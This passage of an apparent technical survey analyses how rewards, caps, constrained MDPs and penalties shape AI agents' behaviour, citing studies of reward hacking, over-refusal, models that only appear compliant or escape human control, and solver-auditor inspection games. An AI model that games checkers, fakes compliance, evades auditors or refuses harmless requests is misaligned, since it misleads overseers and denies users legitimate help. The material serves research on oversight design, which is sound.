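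It is also unclear what counts as an evaluated quality. Wang and Huang argue that a reward model with a single overall score covers only one dimension. But in their own equations the agent maximises a single weighted sum, and if that sum includes every quality with the right weights, there is no distortion. Their paper, which contains no experiments, proposes finding the reward weights by differentiating the reward model. That measures how the score responds to changes in the text or in the model's internal representation of it, but someone still has to work out which changes correspond to accuracy or clarity. They acknowledge that one kind of effort can improve several qualities, and argue that this weakens the distortion without removing it.

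Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, puts a similar trade-off into a model of an economy. A firm's AI agent divides a fixed capacity A between useful work a and an unauthorised task b, such as passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. It maximises

m × profit(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀),

where m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep and ψ is the weight on the unauthorised task. With capacity, prices and m fixed, a higher ψ can only increase b and reduce a.

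When the agent already does some useful work and some diversion, more capacity raises both, but the split can vary widely. In Pinter's numerical example, the economy can settle with about 3% or about 87% of capacity diverted. With m fixed, his formula implies that about 90% of a small addition to capacity goes to useful work in the first case and about 14% in the second.

Both outcomes are possible because diversion makes a loss to all firms more likely. If other agents divert more, each firm expects to keep less of its profit, so its own agent diverts more too. The agents' decisions to divert therefore reinforce one another, even though the two tasks are substitutes for each agent. Wages counteract this, because when useful AI work becomes scarce, wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. In a third equilibrium, with about 35% diverted, diversion falls as ψ rises,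 even though each agent on its own responds in the expected direction. That equilibrium is unstable when agents repeatedly update their expectations to match the latest level of diversion.

### Measured side effects in language models

Several experiments have measured how training a language model on one quality affects another. In most of them, the reward depends on something a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

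*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained four Qwen base models on about 40,000 maths problems. It tested instruction-following on 420 maths prompts with added requirements, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and counted the responses that met all of them. One version of the training also gave a small reward of 0.1 for marking off the reasoning from the answer.

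Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, rewarded models for meeting such requirements in general requests, and had another language model rate how well each response answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10. They averaged the results over five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Rewarded quality | Other quality |
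|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, correctness | maths accuracy 13.59% → 28.39% | requirements met 15.95% → 10.48% |
| the same, with format reward | 13.59% → 24.80% | 15.95% → 14.52% |
| Fu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B, correctness | maths accuracy 1.21% → 14.58% | requirements met 10.00% → 9.52% |
| the same, with format reward | 1.21% → 11.17% | 10.00% → 10.95% |
| Yoon and colleagues: requirements only | requirements met 26.98% → 44.93% | response quality 4.51 → 2.96 |
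| Yoon and colleagues: amended reward | 26.98% → 34.64% | 4.51 → 4.59 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning reduces obedience. Their evidence is strongest for the 7B model, which met all the requirements on 67 prompts before training and 44 after. The 1.5B model lost only two prompts, and with the format reward it gained four. The two maths-specialised models lost four and eight.

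Reasoning length may explain part of the conflict. Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5B reasoning model with different limits on response length, giving no reward to answers cut off by the limit. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), maths accuracy fell from 36.13% to 28.73% and the share of prompts with every requirement met rose from 17.14% to 19.05%. With a limit of about 8,000, accuracy rose to 39.82% and the share fell to 14.29%. The results at these two limits fit the idea that long reasoning helps with maths but makes the model lose track of instructions, although the results at intermediate limits do not move steadily in one direction.

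Yoon and colleagues found a much larger fall in response quality. Their checking program gives full credit to a response that meets the requirements but ignores the question. Leading models also give such responses without the study's training. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantive explanation when asked a question with no added requirements, and the raters scored its quality 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than a list of five numbers, which met the requirement but scored 2.00 for quality.

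Their amended reward adds a bonus of 0.1 to a response that earns some credit from the checker and is about as likely, given the question alone, as the original model's answers. More likely responses get no bonus, because models could otherwise earn it with predictable, repetitive text. On average, both qualities rose, but response quality rose only slightly, and the gain in requirements met was less than half as large as before. This doesn't show that the two qualities are complements, because the designer changed the reward for both.

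A quality may also decline because the reward does not determine it. If many responses earn the same reward, training can drift among them. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that training on checkable rewards alone allows a model's language to drift without limit. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) attributes the loss of instruction-following to models' capacity going to the rewarded skill, and proposes breaking ties with an extra reward for following instructions.

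If the problem is only ties, a small extra reward should repair the neglected quality without lowering the main one, but if the qualities compete for capacity, the main one should suffer. In the table, each reward that improved the neglected quality came with a smaller gain in the main one, which suggests some competition. However, the format reward did not target instruction-following directly, and the trained models may not have reached the optimum for either reward.

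Two other experiments found conflict between qualities that were both in the reward:

- *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) examines a reward for both accuracy and calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Accuracy peaked at about step 400 and then fell, while calibration kept improving.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares reward terms using the same data, seed and number of steps, with random rewards as a control. Models trained with a term for consistent language scored 45.9 on a measure that other training raised to 48.8. A possible reason is that this term discourages switching language even when the user asks for it. The experiment used one model family and one seed per reward.

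Rewarding some qualities can also improve others. In the OpenAI paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and benefit than a model trained with the same amount of computing on the usual data alone. Its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

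In a narrower test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the 5%. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The budget was fixed in both tests, so training on beneficial traits displaced other training, yet most of the measured qualities improved together. The model may have learned a general disposition that affects many qualities at once. An analysis that treats the qualities as separate efforts competing for a budget leaves out this possibility.

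*Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He et al., 2025) reports a more modest success with reasoning models. Using the models' own internal signals as the reward improved instruction-following while maintaining reasoning performance.

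## Restricting the permitted actions

A designer can also change an agent's behaviour by limiting what it may do. A cap forbids every action above some level. A ban removes particular actions but leaves others available above and below them. A limit on expected cost requires the agent's policy as a whole to keep that cost at or below a fixed level, without forbidding any single action.

### Caps and bans in a single decision

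In a single decision with one ordered action, a cap on the action cannot raise the agent's choice except through tie-breaking, whatever the payoffs are. Given any action from the capped set and any action from the original set, the smaller is no higher than the cap, so it belongs to the capped set, and the larger belongs to the original set. The capped set is therefore lower in the strong set order. Every payoff function of a single ordered action is quasi-supermodular, so the set of optimal actions is lower too.

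When the permitted actions are capped, the agent's choice can fall well below the cap. If actions 0 to 3 have payoffs 3, 0, 1 and 5, a cap at 2 moves the choice from action 3 to action 0. If the payoffs have a single peak, the agent chooses the smaller of the cap and the action it would choose without one.

Banning an action in the middle of the range can move the choice in either direction. Removing action 2 from {0, 1, 2, 3} leaves {0, 1, 3}, which is neither higher nor lower than the original set, as with the ban on effort 1 in the machine example. The ban moves the choice from 2 up to 3 if the payoffs are (0, 4, 5, 4.5), and down to 1 if they are (0, 4.5, 5, 4). To be sure of lowering the choice, a designer has to remove action 3 as well, which turns the ban into a cap.

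Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat permissions as a special case of rewards. Their designer attaches a reward to each action, and a forbidden action has a reward of minus infinity. A cap therefore adds 0 to the rewards of actions up to the cap and minus infinity to the rewards of those above it. Because the added reward never rises with the action, it never makes a higher action more attractive relative to a lower one. Banning only action 2 adds (0, 0, −∞, 0), which falls and then rises again, so the same argument does not apply.

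### A cap compared with a penalty

Bergemann and colleagues also use a simple model in which the best action depends on the circumstances. The designer's ideal action, z, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The designer's payoff from action a is −(a − z)² and the agent's is −(a − z − β)², where β is the agent's bias towards higher actions. The agent observes z, but the designer cannot make the rules depend on it. Under a cap c, the agent chooses the smaller of z + β and c.

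A cap corrects the agent when z is slightly below the cap, but it prevents the right action when z is above it. Bergemann and colleagues find that the best cap for a known bias β of up to ½ is 1 − β, so a more biased agent should have a lower cap.

A designer who can change rewards can do better in this model. With a penalty of t per unit of the action, the agent chooses z + β − t/2. Setting t = 2β removes the bias for every z, but the designer has to know β. The table shows the designer's expected loss when it sets the cap and the penalty for a bias of 0.25. The true bias may differ from this value.

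| true bias | no intervention | cap at 0.75 | penalty of 0.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.063 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.109 | 0.063 |

The cap does little harm to an unbiased agent because it affects only the highest actions, whereas the penalty lowers every action by 0.25. If the agent is more biased than the designer thought, the penalty works better.

The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the agent's payoff. If we multiply the payoff by 10, the same penalty lowers the agent's action by only 0.025. The effect of the cap doesn't change, because it depends only on how the agent ranks its actions.

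### Capping one of several components

When an action has several components, a cap on one of them can move the others. In the earlier example of effort on correctness, x, and presentation, y, let the payoff be

4x + 4y − x² − y² − kxy,

and suppose that the designer caps x at 0. The agent then maximises 4y − y² and chooses y = 2, whatever the value of k. So if the efforts are substitutes, with k = 1, the cap raises y from 1.33 to 2. If they are complements, with k = −1, it lowers y from 4 to 2.

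The capped set is lower in the strong set order in both cases. The meet of a capped pair and any other pair has x = 0, so the cap permits it, and their join was permitted before. With complements, the payoff is supermodular, so neither component can rise. With substitutes, we reverse the order on y, as before, and the theorem implies that x falls and y rises. A milder cap moves y in the same direction but by less. With x capped at 1, y is 1.5 for the substitutes and 2.5 for the complements.

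The agent also loses more when the efforts are complements. A cap at 0 reduces its payoff from 5.33 to 4 when k = 1, but from 16 to 4 when k = −1.

### Budgets and other sets that are not ordered

A designer may limit total effort rather than any one component. If the budget is cut from x + y ≤ 6 to x + y ≤ 4, the old and new permitted sets are not comparable in the strong set order, even though the new one seems lower. The pair (1, 3) is within the smaller budget and (5, 1) is within the larger one, but their join, (5, 3), exceeds both budgets.

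Quah (2007), in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, solves this by comparing the sets with a parallelogram instead of the rectangle whose corners are two points, their join and their meet. In the example, the parallelogram's corners are (1, 3), (5, 1), (3, 1), which the smaller budget permits, and (3, 3), which the larger one permits. Moving from (3, 1) to (1, 3) swaps two units of x for two units of y, as does moving from (5, 1) to (3, 3). The larger set is higher for component y if we can complete such a parallelogram for every pair of points, one from each set, in which the point from the smaller set has more y. Quah calls this the C-flexible set order.

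The payoff must satisfy a matching condition: if a swap towards y is worth making at one level of x, it is still worth making when x is higher. Suppose that (1, 3) is optimal under the smaller budget and (5, 1) under the larger. The point (3, 1) was also available under the smaller budget, so the swap from (3, 1) to (1, 3) does not reduce the payoff. The condition then implies that the swap from (5, 1) to (3, 3) does not reduce it either, so (3, 3) must also be optimal under the larger budget.

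In general, for every optimal action under the smaller budget, some optimal action under the larger budget has at least as much y, provided any optimum exists. Likewise, for every optimal action under the larger budget, some optimal action under the smaller budget has no more y.

For two components, we can predict y if the payoff is supermodular and is concave in x for each fixed y. When x is higher, supermodularity means that a given increase in y adds at least as much to the payoff, and concavity means that a given decrease in x reduces the payoff by no more. Predicting x instead of y requires the payoff to be concave in y. The following examples show what can happen without these properties.

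| Payoff | Supermodular | Concave | Optimum at budget 6 | Optimum at budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x + 4y − x² − y² | yes | yes | x = 3, y = 2 | x = 2.5, y = 1.5 |
| 14x + 10y − 2x² − 0.5y² − 1.5xy | no | yes | x = 0.5, y = 5.5 | x = 1, y = 3 |
| x² + 5y | yes | no | x = 6, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 4 |

In the second and third rows, the smaller budget for total effort raises one kind of effort. In the second row, the efforts are substitutes, and the smaller budget cuts y so much that x becomes more valuable and doubles. In the third row, x has increasing returns, so the agent puts all its effort into x when the budget is large and switches to y when it is small.

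Quah shows that the result also covers nonlinear budgets of the form C(x, y) ≤ B if the cost C is continuous, increasing, convex and submodular, as when each component has its own rising marginal cost. His condition on the payoff is also necessary if the prediction must hold for every pair of sets that his order ranks. A weaker condition may be enough for a designer who only wants to shift one linear budget up or down.

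In a supplement to the paper, Quah restates the condition in terms of the slopes of indifference curves, which join pairs with the same payoff. If the payoff rises in both components, the condition on swaps towards y holds exactly when these curves become flatter as x increases at a fixed y. Quah uses this test to study an investor who becomes less risk-averse as wealth grows. Such an investor puts more money into a risky asset when wealth increases, even if the alternative asset is also risky because both returns depend on an uncertain price level.

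### Restrictions in one state change choices in others

In an MDP, a restriction in one state can change the agent's choice in a state that it does not cover. If ΔV(s′) is the change in the value of state s′, the gain from a higher action a′ over a lower action a in an unrestricted state s changes by

γ Σ [p(s′ | s, a′) − p(s′ | s, a)] ΔV(s′).

Restricting the permitted actions cannot help the agent, so ΔV is never positive. The agent therefore moves towards actions that lead to states whose value has fallen less. These may be higher or lower actions, depending on the transitions.

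In the original machine example, a restriction can move the optimal effort either way. At θ = 0.9, the agent makes an effort of 1 in both states, and a good machine is worth 4 more than a poor one. If the designer forbids all effort on poor machines, a poor machine stays poor forever and is worth nothing, while a good machine is worth 5.6. Each unit of effort on a good machine then brings 1.4 in future rewards instead of 1, so the agent raises its effort there from 1 to 2.

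This can increase total effort. An agent that starts with a good machine now keeps it good forever with an effort of 2 per period, so its discounted total rises from 2 to 4. If it starts with a poor machine, the total falls from 2 to 0.

Now suppose that θ = 1.1, so that the agent would choose effort 2 in both states, and that the designer instead forbids effort on good machines. The agent can no longer keep a good machine in good condition or collect the payment for working on it. The gap between the two states shrinks from 4 to 3.12, and the agent reduces its effort on poor machines from 2 to 1.

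Even a cap that applies in every state can raise the action in one of them. Another machine earns 4 per period when good and nothing when poor, with γ = ½. An effort of 1 keeps a good machine good but costs 1.8, because it interrupts production. Without that effort, the machine becomes poor. Only an effort of 2 repairs a poor machine, at a cost of 1. The agent lets the machine break down and then repairs it, because maintenance would add only 1.67 in discounted future rewards, less than its cost. If the designer caps effort at 1 everywhere, the agent can no longer repair the machine, so it raises its effort in the good state from 0 to 1 to prevent a breakdown.

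### A limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP is an MDP in which the expected discounted total of some cost may not exceed a limit L. As before, R and F are a policy's totals of the reward and of a feature, which here is the cost. The agent maximises R subject to F ≤ L.

The usual method replaces the limit with a price. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

R − λ(F − L).

Since λL is a constant, maximising the Lagrangian is the same as solving an ordinary MDP in which each unit of the feature reduces the reward by λ. Suppose that a policy with totals R* and F* maximises the Lagrangian for some λ, and that F* is exactly L. Any other policy that respects the limit satisfies

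R ≤ R − λ(F − L) ≤ R* − λ(F* − L) = R*,

so it cannot do better. The first step holds because F is at most L, and the second because the starred policy maximises the Lagrangian. If the unconstrained optimum already respects the limit, λ is zero and the constraint has no effect.

Raising λ increases the penalty on the feature, so by the occupancy inequality F cannot rise. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies (those that never randomise). As λ rises, the optimal F therefore falls in steps, dropping when another policy becomes optimal and staying constant in between. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that the constrained quantity has this staircase shape in the problem it studies.

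### Why the optimum may mix two policies

If the limit L falls between two steps, no deterministic policy that is optimal for some λ has F equal to L. The agent can then mix the policies on either side of the gap. Both policies maximise the Lagrangian at the multiplier where F drops, so any random mixture of them does too. A mixture with an expected F of L is optimal by the argument above.

*Fast Adaptation of Activity Sensing Policies in Mobile Devices* (2016) gives the required weights. If F₋ and F₊ are the totals just below and just above the critical multiplier, the policy for the higher multiplier should have probability

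q = (F₋ − L)/(F₋ − F₊).

In the act-or-wait example with a bonus of 10, waiting in state s earned 17.1 from 1.71 discounted uses of "act", and acting there earned 15 from one use. The table gives the optimum when the designer limits the expected discounted number of uses.

| limit on uses of "act" | a multiplier that supports it | probability of acting in s | expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
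| 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 17.1 |
| 1.3 | 2.96 | 0.58 | 15.89 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the limit from 1.71 to 1 makes the agent switch from waiting in s to acting there. It has fewer uses available, and a use in s earns 15 while a later use earns only 10. Lowering the limit below 1 reduces the probability of acting in s. Total use equals the limit throughout, so it falls steadily even though the probability of acting in s rises and then falls.

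The limit applies only to the average over many runs. When the limit is 1.3, the agent uses "act" 1.71 times in 42% of runs. Keeping every run within 1.3 requires a stricter constraint, under which the agent's best choice is to act in s every time. The stricter constraint lowers the expected reward from 15.89 to 15.

The shape of the set of all occupancy measures also explains why two policies are enough with one limit. The set has flat sides, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective has an optimum at a corner. Adding one limit cuts the set with a plane, and each new corner lies where the plane crosses an edge between two old corners. With more limits, the agent may have to mix more policies. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves that, under its conditions, N limits require a mixture of at most N +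 1 policies, even with very general state and action spaces.

The formula for q assumes that the agent chooses between the two policies at random once, at the start, and follows the chosen policy for the whole run. The agent can instead randomise each time it visits a state where the policies differ, but the correct probability is then generally different, because each choice affects how often the agent returns to that state. The correct probability of an action is its occupancy in the mixture divided by the total occupancy of the state.

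### Monotone policies under a limit

If both policies in the mixture rise with the state, the constrained optimum keeps much of that structure. *Structural Results on the Optimal Transmission Scheduling Policies and Costs* (Djonin and Krishnamurthy, 2005) studies a transmitter that buffers incoming packets and decides how many to send in each time slot. Sending faster reduces delay but uses disproportionately more power. The transmitter minimises average power subject to a limit on average delay.

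For a fixed multiplier λ, the cost per slot is power plus λ times delay. Delay is proportional to the number of waiting packets, b, and power is a convex function of the number sent, a. The cost is therefore jointly convex in b and a, and the gain from sending more does not shrink as b rises. These are the two conditions that Djonin and Krishnamurthy need, so the value function is convex in b, and the number of packets sent does not fall as the buffer fills, at least until the buffer is almost full. This holds however the channel and the incoming traffic change, as long as the transmitter's actions do not affect them.

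The constrained optimum mixes two policies of this kind. In any state the transmitter uses at most two actions, and both the lower and the higher rise with b. Djonin and Krishnamurthy add, citing earlier work by Ross, that with one constraint there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state.

Knowing this structure greatly reduces the number of policies to search. With 100 buffer levels, five actions and two channel states, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ deterministic policies, but in only about 10¹³ of them does the action never decrease as the buffer level rises.

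To find the critical multiplier, Djonin and Krishnamurthy solve the MDP at some λ, compare the resulting delay with the limit, adjust λ, and repeat with smaller and smaller steps. λ should increase when the delay is too long, but the formula in their paper has the opposite sign, which would move λ away from the critical value.

Later work extends the result to other transmission problems:

- Ngo and Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Monotonicity of Constrained Optimal Transmission Policies in Correlated Fading Channels With ARQ*, allow for failed packets that the transmitter has to send again, and for a buffer with no upper limit. They first prove that the buffer remains stable. They then give conditions on the channel's memory and the transmission cost under which the constrained optimum is a mixture of two policies that rise with the buffer.
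- *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (2011) finds a mixture of two threshold policies. For a given channel and arrival state, the transmitter waits when the buffer is below both thresholds, sends with a fixed probability when it is between them, and always sends when it is above both.
- Djonin and Krishnamurthy (2007), in *MIMO Transmission Control in Fading Channels*, consider a transmitter with several antennas, which minimises power subject to a limit on delay.

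With several antennas, the action is a vector with one component per antenna, but only the total number of bits sent affects the buffer. The action set therefore needs only the most efficient allocation for each total. With four antennas that can each send 0 to 6 bits, this reduces 2,401 allocations to 25 actions, ordered by total.

These structural results can also speed up learning when the transmitter does not know the channel or traffic statistics. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. Djonin and Krishnamurthy, in *Q-Learning Algorithms for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Randomized Monotone Policies*, force these estimates to satisfy the inequalities that make the policy choose higher actions as the buffer fills. They compare three methods of doing this in simulations, and projecting the estimates back onto the set that satisfies the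 inequalities works best under both strict and loose delay limits.

All these theorems describe how the action varies with the buffer under a fixed limit. A designer who tightens the delay limit wants to know how the action changes at a given buffer level. In the discounted version of the basic model, the direction is predictable. Let y = b − a be the number of packets left in the buffer after sending, and treat y as the action. The transmitter's reward in each slot is

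−power(b − y) − λ × delay(b).

Because power is convex, a higher b increases the gain from leaving one more packet. A lower λ reduces the penalty for a high b. So b, y and −λ are complements in the current reward, and maximising over y at each step of value iteration preserves this property.

A higher λ therefore never increases the number of packets left behind, so the transmitter sends at least as many at every buffer level. Tightening the limit either raises λ or puts more weight on the policy for the higher λ, and both increase the number sent. In the act-or-wait example, by contrast, the agent can respond to a tighter limit on "act" by acting earlier.

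## Penalties when the agent has a third option

A larger penalty for violations should produce more compliance if three premises hold:

1. The agent can only comply or violate.
2. The penalty falls on violations alone.
3. The chance of detection stays the same when the penalty changes.

Suppose that violating yields a reward of v before any penalty and complying yields c. The designer detects a violation with probability q and then imposes a penalty of p. The agent's expected gain from complying rather than violating is c − v + qp. This gain rises with p, so a higher penalty can move the agent from violating to complying but never back.

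False positives alone do not reverse this. If the detector also flags compliant behaviour with probability f, the gain becomes c − v + (q − f)p, which still rises with p as long as the detector is more likely to flag violations than compliance. False positives matter much more when the agent has a third option, such as declining the task.

### Declining the task

Suppose violating gives a reward of 10, complying gives 6 and declining gives 4. The detector flags 80% of violations and 10% of compliant behaviour, and it never flags an agent that declines.

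| penalty p | violate: 10 − 0.8p | comply: 6 − 0.1p | decline | choice | chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | violate | 0.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | violate | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 | comply | 0.1 |
| 30 | −14 | 3 | 4 | decline | 0 |

The agent violates when p is below about 5.7, complies when p is between 5.7 and 20, and declines when p is above 20. Compliance therefore rises and then falls as p increases. The agent's exposure to the penalty falls at each switch, from 0.8 to 0.1 to 0, as the occupancy inequality requires.

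Suppose the designer ranks declining highest and violating lowest, so that each step up reduces exposure to the penalty p. The gain from complying over violating is 0.7p − 4, and the gain from declining over complying is 0.1p − 2. Both gains rise with p, so the agent's choice moves up the ranking as p increases. If complying ranks highest instead, single crossing fails, because the gain from complying over declining is 2 − 0.1p, which turns negative at p = 20. Raising the penalty is therefore safe if the designer only wants fewer violations, but above 20 it makes the agent decline a task it would otherwise have done properly.

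The reversal requires both false positives and the option of declining. Without false positives, complying would yield 6 at every penalty, and the agent would never decline. If the designer ruled out declining, the agent would comply at every penalty above 5.7, but it would also have to attempt tasks it should decline.

For a false-positive rate of f, the agent complies when p is between 4/(0.8 − f) and 2/f. Doubling the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 shrinks this range from 5.7–20 to 6.7–10. If the rate is above about 0.27, no penalty makes the agent comply, and it switches directly from violating to declining at p = 7.5. If the rate is 0.1 and the designer pays a bonus of 1 for each completed task that the detector does not flag, the range widens to 4.7–29.

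In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters, using a reward of 1 for a program that passed its tests and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. The final model produced wrong programs in 62% of its attempts at validation problems, counting repeated attempts and abstentions. When they trained with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining instead, the final model abstained 97.5% of the time, gave wrong programs 1% of the time and gave correct ones 1.5% of the time.

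Subtracting 0.1 from every reward doesn't change how the options compare, so the second scheme is equivalent to a penalty of 0.1 for wrong programs and a reward of 0.9 for correct ones. An optimal model would abstain only when its chance of passing was below 10%. Unless nearly all the problems were that hard for it, training had produced a policy well short of the optimum.

### Appearing to comply

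An agent may also avoid a penalty by appearing to comply or by operating where the designer cannot impose it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) includes both responses in an evolutionary model. Each AI system in the model inherits a type instead of choosing between options, and the types that people deploy and copy more often become more common.

Humans evaluate the systems and penalize those they judge to be self-directed by reducing their replication by a fraction π. Each evaluation is wrong with probability ε. Helping humans reduces a system's growth by a fraction c, appearing to help reduces it by c_D, and escaping human control reduces it by c_E. The table shows each type's growth relative to that of a self-directed system without penalties, when ε and c are both 0.1, c_D is 0.15 and c_E is 0.2.

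| type | relative growth | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| self-directed | 1 − (1 − ε)π | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| compliant | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| apparently compliant | 1 − c_D | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| outside human control | 1 − c_E | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The compliant type grows fastest only if

c/(1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c)/(ε(1 − c)).

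With these numbers, the penalty π favours genuine compliance only if it is between about 0.123 and 0.556. A weaker penalty favours self-directed systems, and a stronger one favours systems that only appear compliant, because false positives still penalise genuinely compliant systems. In some cases the lower limit exceeds the upper one, so no penalty favours genuine compliance.

The evaluation would not detect the reversal. It approves 10% of self-directed systems, 90% of compliant ones and all the apparently compliant ones. As the penalty rises, compliant systems replace self-directed ones and apparently compliant systems then replace compliant ones, so measured compliance keeps rising even after genuine compliance has collapsed.

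The upper limit depends on the evaluation's accuracy. Halving the error rate to 0.05 raises the limit above 1, the largest possible penalty, so no penalty is too strong. The limit also depends on the assumption that the evaluation never detects false appearances of compliance. If it detected them even 11% of the time, a stronger penalty would hurt systems that only appear compliant more than compliant ones, and the compliant type would win at every penalty above 0.123.

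Lo and Zhao also assume that no shared failure can affect many copies at once, that humans do not reward helpful systems, and that the costs and the error rate do not change with the penalty. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### When auditors respond to the penalty

A larger penalty can also fail to deter violations when the agent has only two options and there are no false verdicts, if the penalty changes how often anyone checks. Agarwal and colleagues model a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. Both are AI models in training.

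The solver gives an aligned answer with probability x. A misaligned answer brings it an extra payoff Ω, such as the approval it gets for a persuasive but incorrect answer. The auditor checks with probability y. If a check finds misalignment, the solver's reward is lower by P, the penalty. The solver's gain from giving an aligned answer is therefore

yP − Ω.

The auditor earns R for catching a misaligned answer, pays k for every check, and loses a further l if the answer turns out to be aligned. Its gain from checking is

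R − k − x(R + l).

If the solver were always aligned, checking would only cost the auditor, so the auditor would stop. The solver would then do better by misaligning, which would make checking worthwhile again. Provided that P is larger than Ω, R is larger than k, and Ω and k + l are positive, the only equilibrium has both gains equal to zero:

x = (R − k)/(R + l) and y = Ω/P.

The penalty affects how often the auditor checks, but not how often the solver complies. Let Ω = 2, R = 5, k = 1 and l = 0. The following table shows the equilibrium for different rewards.

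| penalty P | reward R for a catch | answers checked | aligned answers | answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 8 | 5 | 25% | 80% | 5% |
| 4 | 10 | 50% | 90% | 5% |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of checks, so the expected penalty for a misaligned answer stays at 2, which exactly offsets the temptation. Penalties become rarer only because the auditor checks less. To get more aligned answers, the designer has to make checking more attractive to the auditor, for example by raising R.

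The occupancy inequality does not apply to this comparison because the auditor is part of the solver's environment and changes its behaviour when the penalty changes. If the chance of a check were fixed, a larger penalty could only increase compliance.

In an extended version of the model with unreliable verdicts, a larger penalty still reduces checking and leaves the solver's rate of aligned behaviour unchanged. Less accurate verdicts weaken deterrence, so the auditor has to check more often to keep the solver indifferent.

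Agarwal and colleagues note that the result is well known in the theory of inspection games as the paradox of penalties. They also cite laboratory experiments that support only part of it. In those experiments, higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. So a larger penalty may still reduce violations, though by less than it would if inspection stayed the same.

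The equilibrium also may not predict how trained models behave. It is not generally stable, and the models may be unable to reach it. Because they adapt gradually, a larger penalty can deter the solver for a while before the auditor becomes less vigilant. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training. In their experiment, a controller repeatedly chose among eight sets of rewards for the solver and the auditor. The share of wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, compared with 59.8% at the end of training under the default set alone.

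This result is encouraging, but each method had only one training run, and the controller changed several rewards at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty. On a separate coding benchmark, the adaptively trained solver gave wrong programs for 57% of problems, compared with 84% for a solver trained with simple fixed rewards, but it also abstained more often and solved fewer problems.

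A designer who can commit to a fixed rate of checking avoids the paradox. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest hidden random reviews of answers the auditor did not flag, so the designer can still see missed errors when the auditor checks less.

### Over-refusal in language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the models often learn to refuse harmless ones too. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Researchers call this over-refusal.

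Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts during safety training. They fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled them. Both refusal rates rose together as training continued.

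This training did not use an explicit penalty, but a simple example with one shows why the two rates might rise together. Suppose a language model cannot distinguish between the prompts in some group, and a share h of them are harmful. Answering earns 1 if the prompt is safe and loses p if it is harmful, while refusing earns 0. Refusing is better when h is above 1/(1 + p). Raising p from 4 to 19 lowers this threshold from 20% to 5%. The language model then refuses more groups of prompts, including the safe prompts in them.

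Lu and colleagues trace the spillover to the effect that training on one prompt has on others. This effect is roughly proportional to the similarity of the two prompts' gradients, or how similarly the model's outputs for them respond to changes in its parameters. They found that harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes had very similar gradients, and that ordinary fine-tuning did little to change this. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

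In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether the wording of refusals matters. They fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. In one version, the safety examples contained only a bare refusal, such as an apology and a statement that the model cannot help, and in another they contained only the reasons the request was harmful. The table shows the change in the share of prompts each model answered when the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048.

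| model | bare refusals: safe prompts | bare refusals: harmful prompts | reasons only: safe prompts | reasons only: harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 16% | 2% → 0% | 71% → 70% | 6% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% → 41% | 1% → 1% | 75% → 68% | 6% → 4% |
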